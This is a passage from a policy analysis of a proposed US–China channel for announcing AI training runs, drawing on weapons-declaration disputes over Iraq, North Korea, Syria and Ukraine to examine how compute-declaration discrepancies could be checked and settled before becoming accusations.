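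Each government would also have to find out about training runs before it could announce them. Neither country appears to make developers report runs in advance, and CAISI's agreements with developers concern testing before release. Karson and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic systems for reporting incidents are underdeveloped, but they would still set up the channel. That is reasonable for alerts, since a few are better than none, but riskier for advance notices, because a run that one government had not heard about would look to the other like one it was hiding.

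The receiving office would need staff who can tell whether a notice's figures make sense. CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration probably have such people or could hire them. Getting the notice to the intelligence analysts who watch foreign data centres may be harder. Norway's rocket warning got stuck in a foreign ministry in 1995, and one of Karson and Koh's options would put the Chinese end of the channel in the foreign ministry too. The agreement should therefore require the receiving office to pass notices on, perhaps within a day, and to confirm that it has done so.

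### Why either government might refuse

Trump has shown little enthusiasm for further commitments. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead in AI. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Although a notice would not limit what American companies could train, it would reveal to China roughly when to expect their next models and how much computation had gone into them. American officials could reasonably question giving a rival that information while the United States is ahead.

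China has a different problem, because its notices could reveal what chips its companies have. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was trying to develop its own chips and was "probably many years behind". Honest Chinese notices would help American officials check that guess. If a notice showed that Chinese chips were better than expected, or that a company had obtained restricted ones, Washington might tighten the controls again.

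Leaving the number of chips out of the notice wouldn't solve this, because an analyst could divide the expected FLOP by the length of the run to estimate how fast the site was working. The governments could replace exact figures with broad bands, but the notices would then explain less of what analysts saw.

The negotiators could keep export controls out of the September talks because an alert about a malfunctioning model need not reveal anything about chips. Keeping them out would be much harder with training notices. Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions in return for joining a channel. Looser export controls would be an obvious demand in return for training notices.

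EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. For training notices, each government might begin by announcing one run of its choice a year, much as Washington and Moscow do with strategic exercises. Neither would learn much about the other's AI, and neither could yet infer anything from an unannounced run. But both would learn whether the notice form made sense and whether the notices reached the analysts who needed them.

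## When have declarations been turned into evidence for an accusation?

No government has yet announced a training run to a rival, so nobody knows how a hostile government would use a mistake in the announcement. But governments or inspectors have used gaps in weapons declarations to accuse Iraq, North Korea, Syria and the United States. The accusers were right about Syria, probably right about North Korea and mostly wrong about Iraq. No independent evidence has backed Russia's charges about laboratories the United States supported in Ukraine.

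### Iraq, December 2002

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors destroyed much of this but left in 1998 with many questions unanswered. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to comply and 30 days to file a complete declaration of its programmes.

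The resolution's fourth paragraph, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, also stated in advance that false statements or omissions in the declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply" would be a further material breach. A material breach is a violation serious enough to free the other side from its own obligations. In Washington's view, such a breach would revive the Council's 1990 permission to use force.

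If the word "and" in Resolution 1441 joined two conditions, an omission alone was not enough for a breach, and Iraq would also have to obstruct the inspectors. The US Justice Department's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) concluded that false statements or omissions alone would be enough. The opinion is dated 7 December 2002, the day Iraq handed over the declaration, so the department had decided what an error would mean before anyone could have found one. The Arms Control Association cites a UN official who also thought a false declaration sufficient, but it points out that the same paragraph of the resolution sent any breach to the Security Council for assessment.

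Iraq denied having any banned weapons in a declaration of about 12,000 pages, according to RFE/RL (2002). On 19 December the US State Department published *Illustrative Examples of Omissions From the Iraqi Declaration* (2002), a list of what the American government thought was missing.

The first item, on anthrax, is typical of the method. UN inspectors had concluded in the 1990s that Iraq could not account for at least 2,160 kilograms of growth media, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. American officials calculated that this was enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax, three times what Iraq had declared, and asked why the declaration ignored "these dangerous agents". In asking this, they assumed without evidence that the anthrax existed. The inspectors had established only that some nutrient was missing, and Iraq might have used it, thrown it away or lost the records.

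According to the list, Iraq had also left out its efforts to buy uranium from Niger. The next day, the White House's *Global Message* (2002) said the gaps were not accidents, editing oversights or technical mistakes, and declared Iraq in material breach.

The inspectors were also dissatisfied, but neither Hans Blix, who led the UN team, nor Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA said that the gaps in the declaration proved Iraq had weapons. Blix said that the declaration did not resolve the questions left open in 1998, so nobody could be confident that the old materials were gone, PBS (2002) reported. ElBaradei said it could be some time before his agency knew whether the declaration was true. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, called the declaration a catalogue of "recycled information and flagrant omissions".

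In early 2003 the United States and Britain proposed another resolution. Its text, published by CBS News, again cited the clause on false statements. They withdrew it when they could not get enough votes, and invaded Iraq in March.

The Niger claim had already been discredited on 7 March, when ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents behind the reports of a uranium deal were not authentic. Washington had therefore accused Iraq of failing to declare a purchase for which the main evidence was forged, and Iraqi officials could not have prevented the accusation by writing the declaration more carefully.

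Inspectors confirmed one violation before the war. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests, beyond the 150-kilometre limit, and Iraq was destroying its stock under UN supervision when the invasion began. After the war, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than a year. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no stocks of banned weapons in 2003, although Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. Much of what Iraq could not account for apparently no longer existed, but Iraq lacked the records to prove it.

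### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea's declaration contained a much smaller claim, which inspectors could test in a laboratory. A nuclear reactor makes plutonium inside its fuel, and separating out that plutonium, called reprocessing, leaves radioactive waste. In its first report to the IAEA, on 4 May 1992, North Korea listed the nuclear material it held. It said it had reprocessed fuel once, in 1990, and by the usual account it declared only about 90 grams of plutonium, compared with the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

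Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. Plutonium comes in several isotopes, which are atoms of slightly different weight, and their proportions depend on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should therefore match, but these did not. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown anyone. The IAEA acknowledged that the analysis could not determine whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

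The agency's experts discussed the results with North Korean officials from the summer of 1992 until February 1993. They cleared up some minor inconsistencies, but the major ones remained.

Meanwhile the United States gave the agency satellite images of two structures that were missing from North Korea's report. Both were of a type that usually holds nuclear waste, and according to a United Nations account, the North Koreans had camouflaged them by planting trees and by other means. Waste from inside could have shown how much plutonium the country had really separated. North Korea refused to let inspectors in, saying the buildings were military.

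On 9 February 1993 Blix, who then headed the IAEA, demanded a special inspection, the agency's procedure for visiting places a state has not declared. North Korea rejected the demand. The agency's board backed Blix on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the IAEA offered, without success, to discuss ways of protecting military secrets at the two sites. That month the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

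Withdrawal from the treaty takes three months, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. According to WISE, a group critical of nuclear power, North Korea then said that it had already left and had suspended its withdrawal only for the sake of talks with Washington, while Western lawyers said it was still a member.

North Korea replied that the charge was political. In September 1993 its minister Choi told the agency, in a message kept by the United Nations, that it must not simply insist on inspections. The complaint had some merit, because an international agency had used spy satellite pictures from North Korea's main enemy. But the agency had taken and analysed the samples itself, and they would have led to the same question without the pictures.

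The question has never been fully answered. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the reactor and postponed inspection of the two sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty the following month and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The test showed that North Korea could build a bomb, but not how much plutonium it had hidden in 1992, since it had separated more in the meantime. American intelligence agencies had guessed in the early 1990s that it had enough for one or two bombs. The discrepancy supported the charge that some plutonium was missing, but did not by itself support that estimate of the amount.

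### Syria, from 2013

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Facing American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks. It declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to the Middle East website Al-Bab (2025). In 2014 foreign governments helped remove all the chemicals that Syria had declared, and later destroyed them. Some people on social media took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left, though the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared.

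OPCW staff then spent years comparing the list with samples, interviews and documents. At Barzah, a research centre near Damascus, they found a chemical that can form when a Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled kind, breaks down in water. According to Al-Bab (2020), the Syrians promised to look into it but had still not given an adequate explanation two years later. The OPCW also regarded one building as a former weapons factory, but the Syrians denied it had ever been one. Syria amended its declaration several times, thereby admitting that the first version had been incomplete.

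After 24 rounds of consultations, Syria refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts, and the 25th round could not take place. In November 2022 the Security Council heard that Syria had not supplied documents requested since 2019, according to Global Issues' *‘Gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies’ continue over Syria’s chemical weapons stance* (2022).

The OPCW's political bodies moved slowly too. In July 2020, after the agency's investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for three chemical attacks in March 2017, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved and resolve the other gaps in its declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote, a penalty they had never imposed before. The American missile strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 responded to chemical attacks, not to gaps in its declaration.

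Russia defended Assad throughout. In November 2017 it vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW inquiry, weeks after the inquiry had blamed Syria for a sarin attack, and in 2021 it voted against the suspension. Russian diplomats argued that Western governments were using the gaps to put pressure on Damascus. They were at least partly right about the motives, because several of those governments wanted Assad gone, but this did not explain the samples.

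Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a report from May, gives their first results. Syria had by then declared 26 locations, and the agency had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025. At that pace, visiting them all would take about seven years. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. A team had just found dozens of munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents at several undeclared sites. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) adds that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

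In June 2026 Syria's new government declared another production facility, two storage sites, an ingredient for nerve agents and the munitions, which were empty. In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting on 3 September.

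Syria had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents by mid-October (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). Inspectors identified suspected weapons equipment in early November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Late that month, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

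The OPCW has recorded 26 issues with Syria's declaration since 2014. In September 2026, seven were resolved and 19 were still open, the same number as in November 2020. A state that is open with inspectors can still keep poor records. In January 2026, inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

Russia still has doubts. At the September meeting its representative praised the new government but said there was no clear proof that the finds belonged to Assad's programme, because armed groups had held much of the country and some had used chemical weapons. Islamic State did use them, but it had no air force and so little apparent use for aerial bombs. The new Syrian government has an obvious interest in blaming its predecessor, but OPCW inspectors have seen the bombs and checked them against the new declaration.

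### The laboratories in Ukraine, 2022

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have instead exchanged yearly reports, which cover topics such as high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes and unusual disease outbreaks. The reports are a confidence-building measure, and many members don't file them.

For about ten years, Russia had complained about American support for laboratories in Ukraine and other former Soviet republics. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders 2023) calls this a low-level disinformation campaign. Shortly after invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russia turned the campaign into a formal case. In June it sent the United States a diplomatic note with questions. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Washington replied that the note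 contained no actual questions. Russia then used Article V of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention to call a meeting of the members in Geneva.

Russia cited omissions from the annual returns, but they were a minor part of its case. The Russian Federation's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022) discusses the returns in the second of its 17 paragraphs. It states that the American returns lack data on projects outside the United States or on their funding, that Washington never properly answered Russian questions about these, and that American secrecy confirms the charges.

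The returns may well have been complete. The form asks about biological defence programmes on a state's own territory or under its control elsewhere. Washington maintained that the laboratories were Ukrainian and did public health work, so there was nothing to enter. Russia later proposed obliging members to declare their biological activities abroad, according to *Russia floats bioweapons proposal*, which suggests that the existing rules did not clearly require it.

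Most of the paper relies on documents that Russia said it had captured in Ukraine. They record, for instance, 422 storage units of cholera and 32 of anthrax at an anti-plague institute in Odesa, which Russia thought too many for peaceful purposes. But the paper quotes a 2005 agreement to keep dangerous germs at the laboratories that the Pentagon assisted, and moving collections into fewer, safer buildings would make the stocks in those buildings larger. The paper also cites an American patent for a drone that releases infected mosquitoes as evidence that someone must have built the container. But American patent law requires a description from which an expert could build the invention, not a finished machine.

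Another Russian paper in United Nations records (2022) puts the number of laboratories at 46. The Pentagon had published the same number that June in a fact sheet about the laboratories, clinics and other sites it had helped over two decades. Whether or not Russia took the figure from there, a number that Washington had released to show its openness also became part of Russia's accusation.

The meeting lasted from 5 to 9 September. Representatives of 89 member states heard the three governments in eight closed sessions and reached no agreement, Quinn (2022) reports in *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*. Only a few states, including China and Iran, supported further investigation of the laboratories, according to Think Global Health. The American delegation said it had exposed the allegations as disinformation.

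On 24 October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI. UN disarmament officials repeated that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. The Russian ambassador answered that they were relying on Ukraine's own returns, which they had no means of checking (Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022)). Russia had thus used America's returns against it for what they left out and dismissed Ukraine's because nobody had verified them. (Ukraine publishes its returns. Russia does not.)

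Russia proposed that a commission of all 15 Council members investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal failed, but the vote did not fully clear the laboratories, since most of the Council did not take a side. No independent body has since found evidence of a weapons programme there.

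### Did the gap cause the accusation?

These four cases are useful for comparing what happened once an accusation had begun, but they can't show how often declarations lead to accusations, because this section includes only cases where one did. The OPCW finds more than 500 mismatches a year in chemical trade figures, and none is known to have led to an accusation.

| | Iraq | North Korea | Syria | Ukraine laboratories |
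|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence set against the declaration | Old unanswered questions, American intelligence | The IAEA's samples, American satellite images | The OPCW's samples and interviews | Captured documents |
| Main accuser | United States | IAEA | OPCW, then many governments | Russia |
| Use of the charge | To justify an invasion | To demand an inspection | To suspend voting rights | To justify a war already begun |
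| Later finding | No stocks of banned weapons | Amount of plutonium still unknown | Undeclared munitions | No evidence of weapons |

In every case, someone had distrusted the accused government before the declaration, so we can't use earlier suspicion to tell an honest charge from a pretext. How the accuser responded to an answer is a better indication.

The IAEA dropped its smaller questions when North Korea explained them, and the OPCW closed seven of the 26 issues it had raised about Syria. Washington did not narrow its case against Iraq in the same way, even after the Niger documents were found to be false two weeks before the invasion. Russia heard a week of answers to its complaint in Geneva, then took it to the Security Council with the charges essentially unchanged.

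There is other evidence that Washington had made up its mind before it found gaps in Iraq's declaration. A news file from the US State Department (2002) noted that December that Congress had passed a law calling for regime change in Iraq several years earlier. Powell said on 16 December that his government had approached the declaration with scepticism from the beginning, according to RFE/RL (2002). Scepticism was reasonable in itself, because Iraq had denied having a biological weapons programme until it was caught out in 1995. American intelligence agencies also believed in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and many of the officials who listed the omissions were probably sincere. But an honest and complete declaration would have said that Iraq had no such weapons, as this one did, and it is hard to imagine Washington accepting it.

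The Russian case is clearer. Russia formally complained about the returns months after it invaded, so the omissions can't have caused the war. If the American returns had listed every laboratory in Ukraine, Russia could have quoted that list instead of pointing to what was missing.

The charge against Syria is hard to classify as either honest or pretextual. Governments that wanted Assad to fall had a strong motive to exploit the gaps in Syria's declaration, and the gaps were real. Russia urged diplomats to discount the charge because of who was making it, but they would have been wrong to do so.

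### Who could test the charge?

In North Korea and Syria, an international agency found the discrepancy through its own laboratory work and could explain to other governments how it had done so. Each agency then depended on the accused state for access. North Korea refused it, and Syria allowed so little that only a revolution settled the matter. In both cases, the state's resistance to inspection became the most persuasive evidence against it. Treating resistance as evidence is reasonable up to a point, but Iraq had also obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, and by 2003 it had no stocks to hide.

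Inspectors with wide powers worked in Iraq from November 2002. They had exposed the Niger forgery and begun destroying the missiles, and were still making progress when the United States and its allies invaded. An independent body was testing the accusation, but nothing obliged the accusers to wait for the result. The inspectors' work may have had more effect on other governments. Most Security Council members were unwilling to authorise the war, and Blix's and ElBaradei's reports gave them findings to cite besides their own doubts.

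Nobody could test the charges about Ukraine in this way. UN officials could say only that they had seen no evidence, which is weak reassurance because their office had no power to investigate. Russia's proposed commission would not have solved the problem, because it would have consisted of diplomats from the Council's member states, including Russia and the United States. A declaration that no one can verify does little to help an innocent state that has been accused, and the ten abstentions may reflect that.

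### When the rules turn an error into a breach

Resolution 1441 was the only one of the four sets of rules that defined an omission as a serious violation in advance. It made no distinction between hiding a missile and leaving out a page. A 12,000-page declaration was bound to contain mistakes. Even if each page had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance that every page was correct would be about six in a million. The United States could therefore be almost certain of finding a breach before reading the declaration. The Security Council was still supposed to assess any breach, but the United States and Britain went to war without its decision.

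The other rules required a vote at each step. The IAEA's board had to support the special inspection and then decide separately that North Korea was in breach. OPCW members took nearly seven years to go from the first doubts about Syria's declaration to a suspension. An omission from a biological return has no legal consequence, so Russia needed captured documents and two other articles of the Convention to build a case.

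Slow procedures also do harm. Syria kept undeclared munitions for more than a decade while the OPCW sent letters and held consultations, and the Syrian air force used chemical weapons during that time. A firm deadline and a guaranteed penalty might have forced Syria to disclose the munitions sooner, though this is far from certain because Russia was protecting Assad. The flaw in the Iraqi rule was that it attached the gravest consequence to any gap in a declaration, when it could have reserved that consequence for a refusal to let inspectors resolve the gap.

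Among proposals for AI, MIRI's draft treaty is the most similar to Resolution 1441, because its presumption about superintelligence could make even a misjudged training run a grave violation.

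## How can a discrepancy be settled before it becomes an accusation?

Many wrong figures in AI declarations would be honest mistakes, because developers don't always know how much computation they have used. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on 288 chips at Nvidia. Software reported that the chips were working at 54 per cent of their peak speed, but counters inside the chips showed 26 per cent. The software's formula did not suit the model's design, so it counted operations that the chips never performed.

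A government that in good faith copied the software's figure into a declaration would have declared more than twice the true amount. An inspector with access to the counters would have found a gap far outside the European Commission's 30 per cent margin.

### Why chips and days do not give a total

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a little larger than Horinger, might spend 90 days training one model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the total number of operations is the number of chips multiplied by their running time, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they actually reach. At full utilisation the chips would perform 7.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 30 per cent the total would be about 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and at 50 per cent about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

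Real training runs differ by this much or more. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its Llama 3.1 models, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Pedersen and colleagues give 35 to 50 per cent as the healthy range, but training averaged only about 20 per cent when they reviewed Nvidia's own clusters over two weeks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for a language model's pretraining when it ran steadily, and 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. At 18 per cent, the site in the example would have performed only 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

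An observer who knows only the number of chips and days therefore can't tell whether a declaration of 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is more accurate than one of 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If a treaty set its limit at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the same observations would fit both a legal run and a violation.

A power meter would narrow the range somewhat, since busy chips tend to draw more electricity. However, chips can also be busy waiting for data from memory, and according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), power should not be expected to rise in step with useful computation in that case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* states that power may be an even poorer guide if the operator is trying to deceive the observer.

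The counters inside the chips are more accurate. In controlled tests by Pedersen and colleagues, they measured utilisation to within about two percentage points after a correction. But they record every operation, including calculations that the chips repeat to save memory, and the European Commission lets developers leave these repeated calculations out. A developer and an inspector could therefore both follow their instructions and arrive at different totals.

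Other counting rules cause larger gaps. The Commission does not count safety tests, failed experiments with machine-made data, or the training of separate models that score answers. If the site in the example ran at 40 per cent but spent a quarter of its time on such work, the operator could correctly declare 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP while an observer calculated 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. *Planner-R1* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, counts the computation that updates the model's parameters but not the computation that generates the answers, which it puts at roughly the same order of magnitude.

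Developers can also estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data, without looking at the chips. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, compares the two approaches and points to the need for standard methods, particularly for models with complex designs. Two governments would need to agree on such a method before they could interpret a difference between their figures.

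### What a discrepancy proves

Suppose states file 200 declarations in a year and one conceals a violation. Suppose also that checks detect a violation 80 per cent of the time, but find discrepancies in 5 per cent of honest declarations too. These numbers are illustrative, because there are no AI declarations to count yet.

On average, the checks would find 0.8 violations and about 10 honest discrepancies. About 7 per cent of the discrepancies would be violations, so a government that accused its rival over every discrepancy would be wrong more than nine times in ten. If honest discrepancies were as common as in the chemical trade figures for 2019 (71 per cent), there would be about 141 of them, and only about 0.6 per cent of all discrepancies would be violations.

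The odds change quickly if someone asks for an explanation first. Suppose a query clears up nine in ten honest discrepancies but never clears a real violation, and a technical review does the same with the remaining cases. With honest discrepancies at 5 per cent, the numbers would be as follows.

| Stage | Honest discrepancies left | Violations left | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
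| Before any query | 10 | 0.8 | About 7% |
| After a query | 1 | 0.8 | About 45% |
| After a technical review | 0.1 | 0.8 | About 89% |

A discrepancy is weak evidence of a violation on the first day but strong evidence if it survives both stages. The assumptions are optimistic, though, because a state that cheats can prepare a plausible answer in advance. If half the violators escaped detection by answering the query this way, violators would make up about 29 per cent of the cases left after that stage.

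### Five steps before a charge

An agreement could require states to take certain steps before anyone makes a formal charge. The deadlines in the middle column are invented. The last column gives the closest rule in *If Anyone Builds It*, the web version of MIRI's draft.

| Step | Example rule | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerances | The parties publish margins and counting rules before the first declaration | No stated margin of error |
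| Correction | No penalty within 30 days of filing | A state that discovers an over-limit run must report and halt it |
| Private query | A first reply within 5 days and a full one within 30 | Acknowledgement in 36 hours and clarification in 5 days |
| Technical review | Starts automatically if the reply doesn't settle the matter | Takes place if the council asks for it |
| Inspection | Access within 24 hours | Majority vote of the council, then access within 24 hours |
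| Formal charge | Only after the other steps | The council decides whether there was a violation |

### Tolerances and corrections

Published tolerances prevent arguments about differences that prove nothing. Both governments know beforehand which gaps they will ignore, so a minister can't later object to an 8 per cent error that falls within the tolerance. The parties could set the tolerances by comparing figures for a trial year in which a discrepancy has no consequences, which would show them how far apart honest estimates usually are.

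The drawback is that a cheating state also knows the margin and can try to stay within it. Suppose a wider margin reduced honest discrepancies from 5 to 1 per cent but also halved the chance of detecting a violation, from 80 to 40 per cent. About one discrepancy in six would then be a violation, instead of one in thirteen, but most violations would go unnoticed. This might be acceptable if a single violation did little harm. MIRI's drafters think that one could lead to human extinction, so they would reasonably reject the wider margin.

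Reviewers can make a margin of error harder to exploit by looking at many declarations together. If honest errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that ten in a row are too low is 1 in 1,024. A state with that record should have to explain it. The explanation might still be innocent, since one faulty formula in a company's software could push every figure the same way.

The parties also need a period in which they can correct their figures without being punished, which makes it safer to admit a mistake than to hide it. Without one, an engineer who finds a mistake in a company's software will be slow to report it if the report could start an international dispute, and the company's government may prefer not to know.

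A state could abuse the correction period by deliberately declaring a low figure and correcting it only when it learns that inspectors are coming. Many officials suspected Iran of something similar when it disclosed Fordow in 2009. The parties could agree to keep a correction off the state's record only if the state makes it before the other side asks about that particular figure. The state could still correct the figure later, but the correction would go on its record.

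Under MIRI's draft, a state that discovers an over-limit run on its territory must report and stop it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. But *If Anyone Builds It* offers no protection to a state that does this. The report would itself be evidence of a violation, so a government might be tempted to stop the run without reporting it.

### Asking privately

If the period for corrections has passed, the state with doubts should ask the other government about the discrepancy before telling anyone else. The question should identify the site, the dates and the two figures that don't match, and it should not mention a violation. Asking privately gives officials a chance to look for the mistake, since they will mainly want to defend their country if they read about it in a newspaper.

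Sending a query carries two serious risks. It warns a cheat, who may destroy files or move chips before inspectors arrive. It may also reveal how the government asking learned of the problem, for instance through a spy in the company. Governments can reduce the second risk by asking only about things that a satellite or customs record could have shown. The first risk is harder to remove, and depends largely on whether the operator has already handed over records that it can no longer change.

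Under MIRI's draft, a state with doubts about another must share its concern with the head of the agency and the whole Executive Council when it notifies the other state. In the web version, the council has 15 members, who all hear the suspicion before the other state has answered. In the later version by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China, so a dispute between those two could stay between them.

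The draft's deadlines are also very short. Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the chemical weapons treaty, which allows up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. They chose five because AI advances quickly, and think even five days may be too long. They hope governments will wait for a ruling before resorting to sabotage or force.

The draft's urgency makes more sense given its low limit on training. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site in the example would perform 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in five days, or 17 times the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. It would need nearly ten months to reach 10<sup>27</sup>, the looser limit in some other proposals. Under that limit, governments would usually have time to give engineers a month to check their figures.

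Five days is probably enough to confirm that a site trained a model in April, but not to find an error like Nvidia's. A short first reply followed by a fuller one would handle both cases. If the disputed run is still under way, the owner could offer to pause it while continuing to serve customers. The pause should end automatically after, say, ten days unless a reviewer finds a reason to extend it. Otherwise a rival could hold up a competitor's work by asking questions.

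### Review and inspection

A neutral technical body can look at material that neither government would show the other, such as the code that counted the operations. The European Commission already expects developers to document how they made their estimates, what they assumed and how uncertain the result is. With similar documents, a reviewer could repeat the calculation and perhaps find that only one side had counted failed experiments.

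Neutral experts may be hard to find, because many of the people who understand very large training runs work for companies in the two countries most likely to quarrel. A review also takes time, and a losing government can accuse the reviewers of bias, though others can check the reviewers' method if it is published. In MIRI's draft, the technical staff may collect documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution, but only if the council asks them to. An automatic review seems better, since a council member could otherwise block a review to protect an ally. The draft also sets no deadline for the council's deliberations, so a case that reached it in five days could remain there for months.

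If the review fails, inspectors can visit the site and check it against its registry entry, which would settle many disputes about facilities. A hostile government might ask for visits mainly to spy or to disrupt work, but MIRI's draft sets some sensible limits. Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the team, a state can receive at most 20 such inspections a year, and inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. While the inspectors are on their way, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

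The two versions differ most over who can order an inspection. In *If Anyone Builds It*, eight of the 15 council members must agree, so the result may depend on how many allies the accused state has on the council. Scher and colleagues require consensus, so as long as the United States and China are the only members, each can veto an inspection of its own sites.

Scher and his co-authors propose other rules that partly make up for each government's veto over inspections. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval before any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could begin, and the technical body would give both governments all its information unfiltered. These rules should prevent many disputes about declared runs. They would do much less about a suspected secret site, where one government would most want an inspection and the other would have the most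 reason to veto it. The parties could instead let an inspection proceed unless a large majority voted to stop it. That would lead to some needless visits, but no government could block an inspection on its own.

A state should make a formal charge only after these steps. By then it should be able to name the disputed figure, the agreed margin, the answer it received and the reviewers' finding. An exception for emergencies may still be justified, because a state that believes a dangerous model is days from completion will not wait for the reviewers. But the exception should require the accuser to explain publicly why it couldn't wait and to submit its evidence for review at once.

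### Does breaking the limit prove an aim?

Under MIRI's draft, a formal charge is much more serious than the evidence may justify. In both versions, AI development that the agency has not authorised and that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

To justify a protective action such as a military strike, an accuser therefore only has to show that somebody carried out an unauthorised run above the limit, not what the aim was.

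Suppose the agency approves a run that the developer expects to use 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but the run uses 1.05 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total is about 17 per cent above the estimate, well within the Commission's margin, but it exceeds the draft's limit. The draft doesn't specify whether the approval still covers the run. If the approval doesn't, the treaty treats a hospital or university that underestimated its compute the same way as a developer trying to build superintelligence.

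The drafters have a reason to avoid arguments about intentions, since a developer's stated purpose is so hard to check. They also want to prevent superintelligence from being built by accident, but that is a reason to ban large runs whatever their purpose, which the draft already does. The agency could stop an over-limit run without assuming anything about the people behind it, so the presumption mostly adds a serious accusation.

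The draft also does not require an accuser to finish the dispute procedure before acting. Protective actions are supposed to come after measures such as sanctions, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The acting state would presumably decide what counts as an emergency, and the council would review the decision afterwards.

It would be fairer to presume a violation only if a state refuses to answer a query, blocks an inspection or exceeds the limit by a large multiple, and to let the state rebut that presumption with evidence. This would avoid the flaw in Resolution 1441 on Iraq and give an innocent government a strong reason to cooperate, since its answers could clear it.

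### Records that nobody can rewrite later

A query in June about a training run in April is hard to answer. Inspectors can count the chips, but ordinary chips don't keep a trustworthy record of what they ran, and the operator could have edited its own logs. The operator can solve part of this problem by committing to its records as it makes them.

An operator can show that it has not altered its activity log by using a hash, a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the file from its hash. Suppose the operator gives a neutral agency a hash of its log every night. If a rival later asks about 14 April, the operator shows that day's log to a reviewer, who calculates its hash and compares it with the one the agency received that night. If they match, the operator has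 not changed the log since.

The operator could still have written a false log on 14 April. A reviewer can test the log by rerunning part of the declared work. During training, the operator can hand over a hash of each saved copy of the model. The reviewer picks a stretch between two copies, repeats the training with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the second copy. The operator doesn't know in advance which stretch the reviewer will choose.

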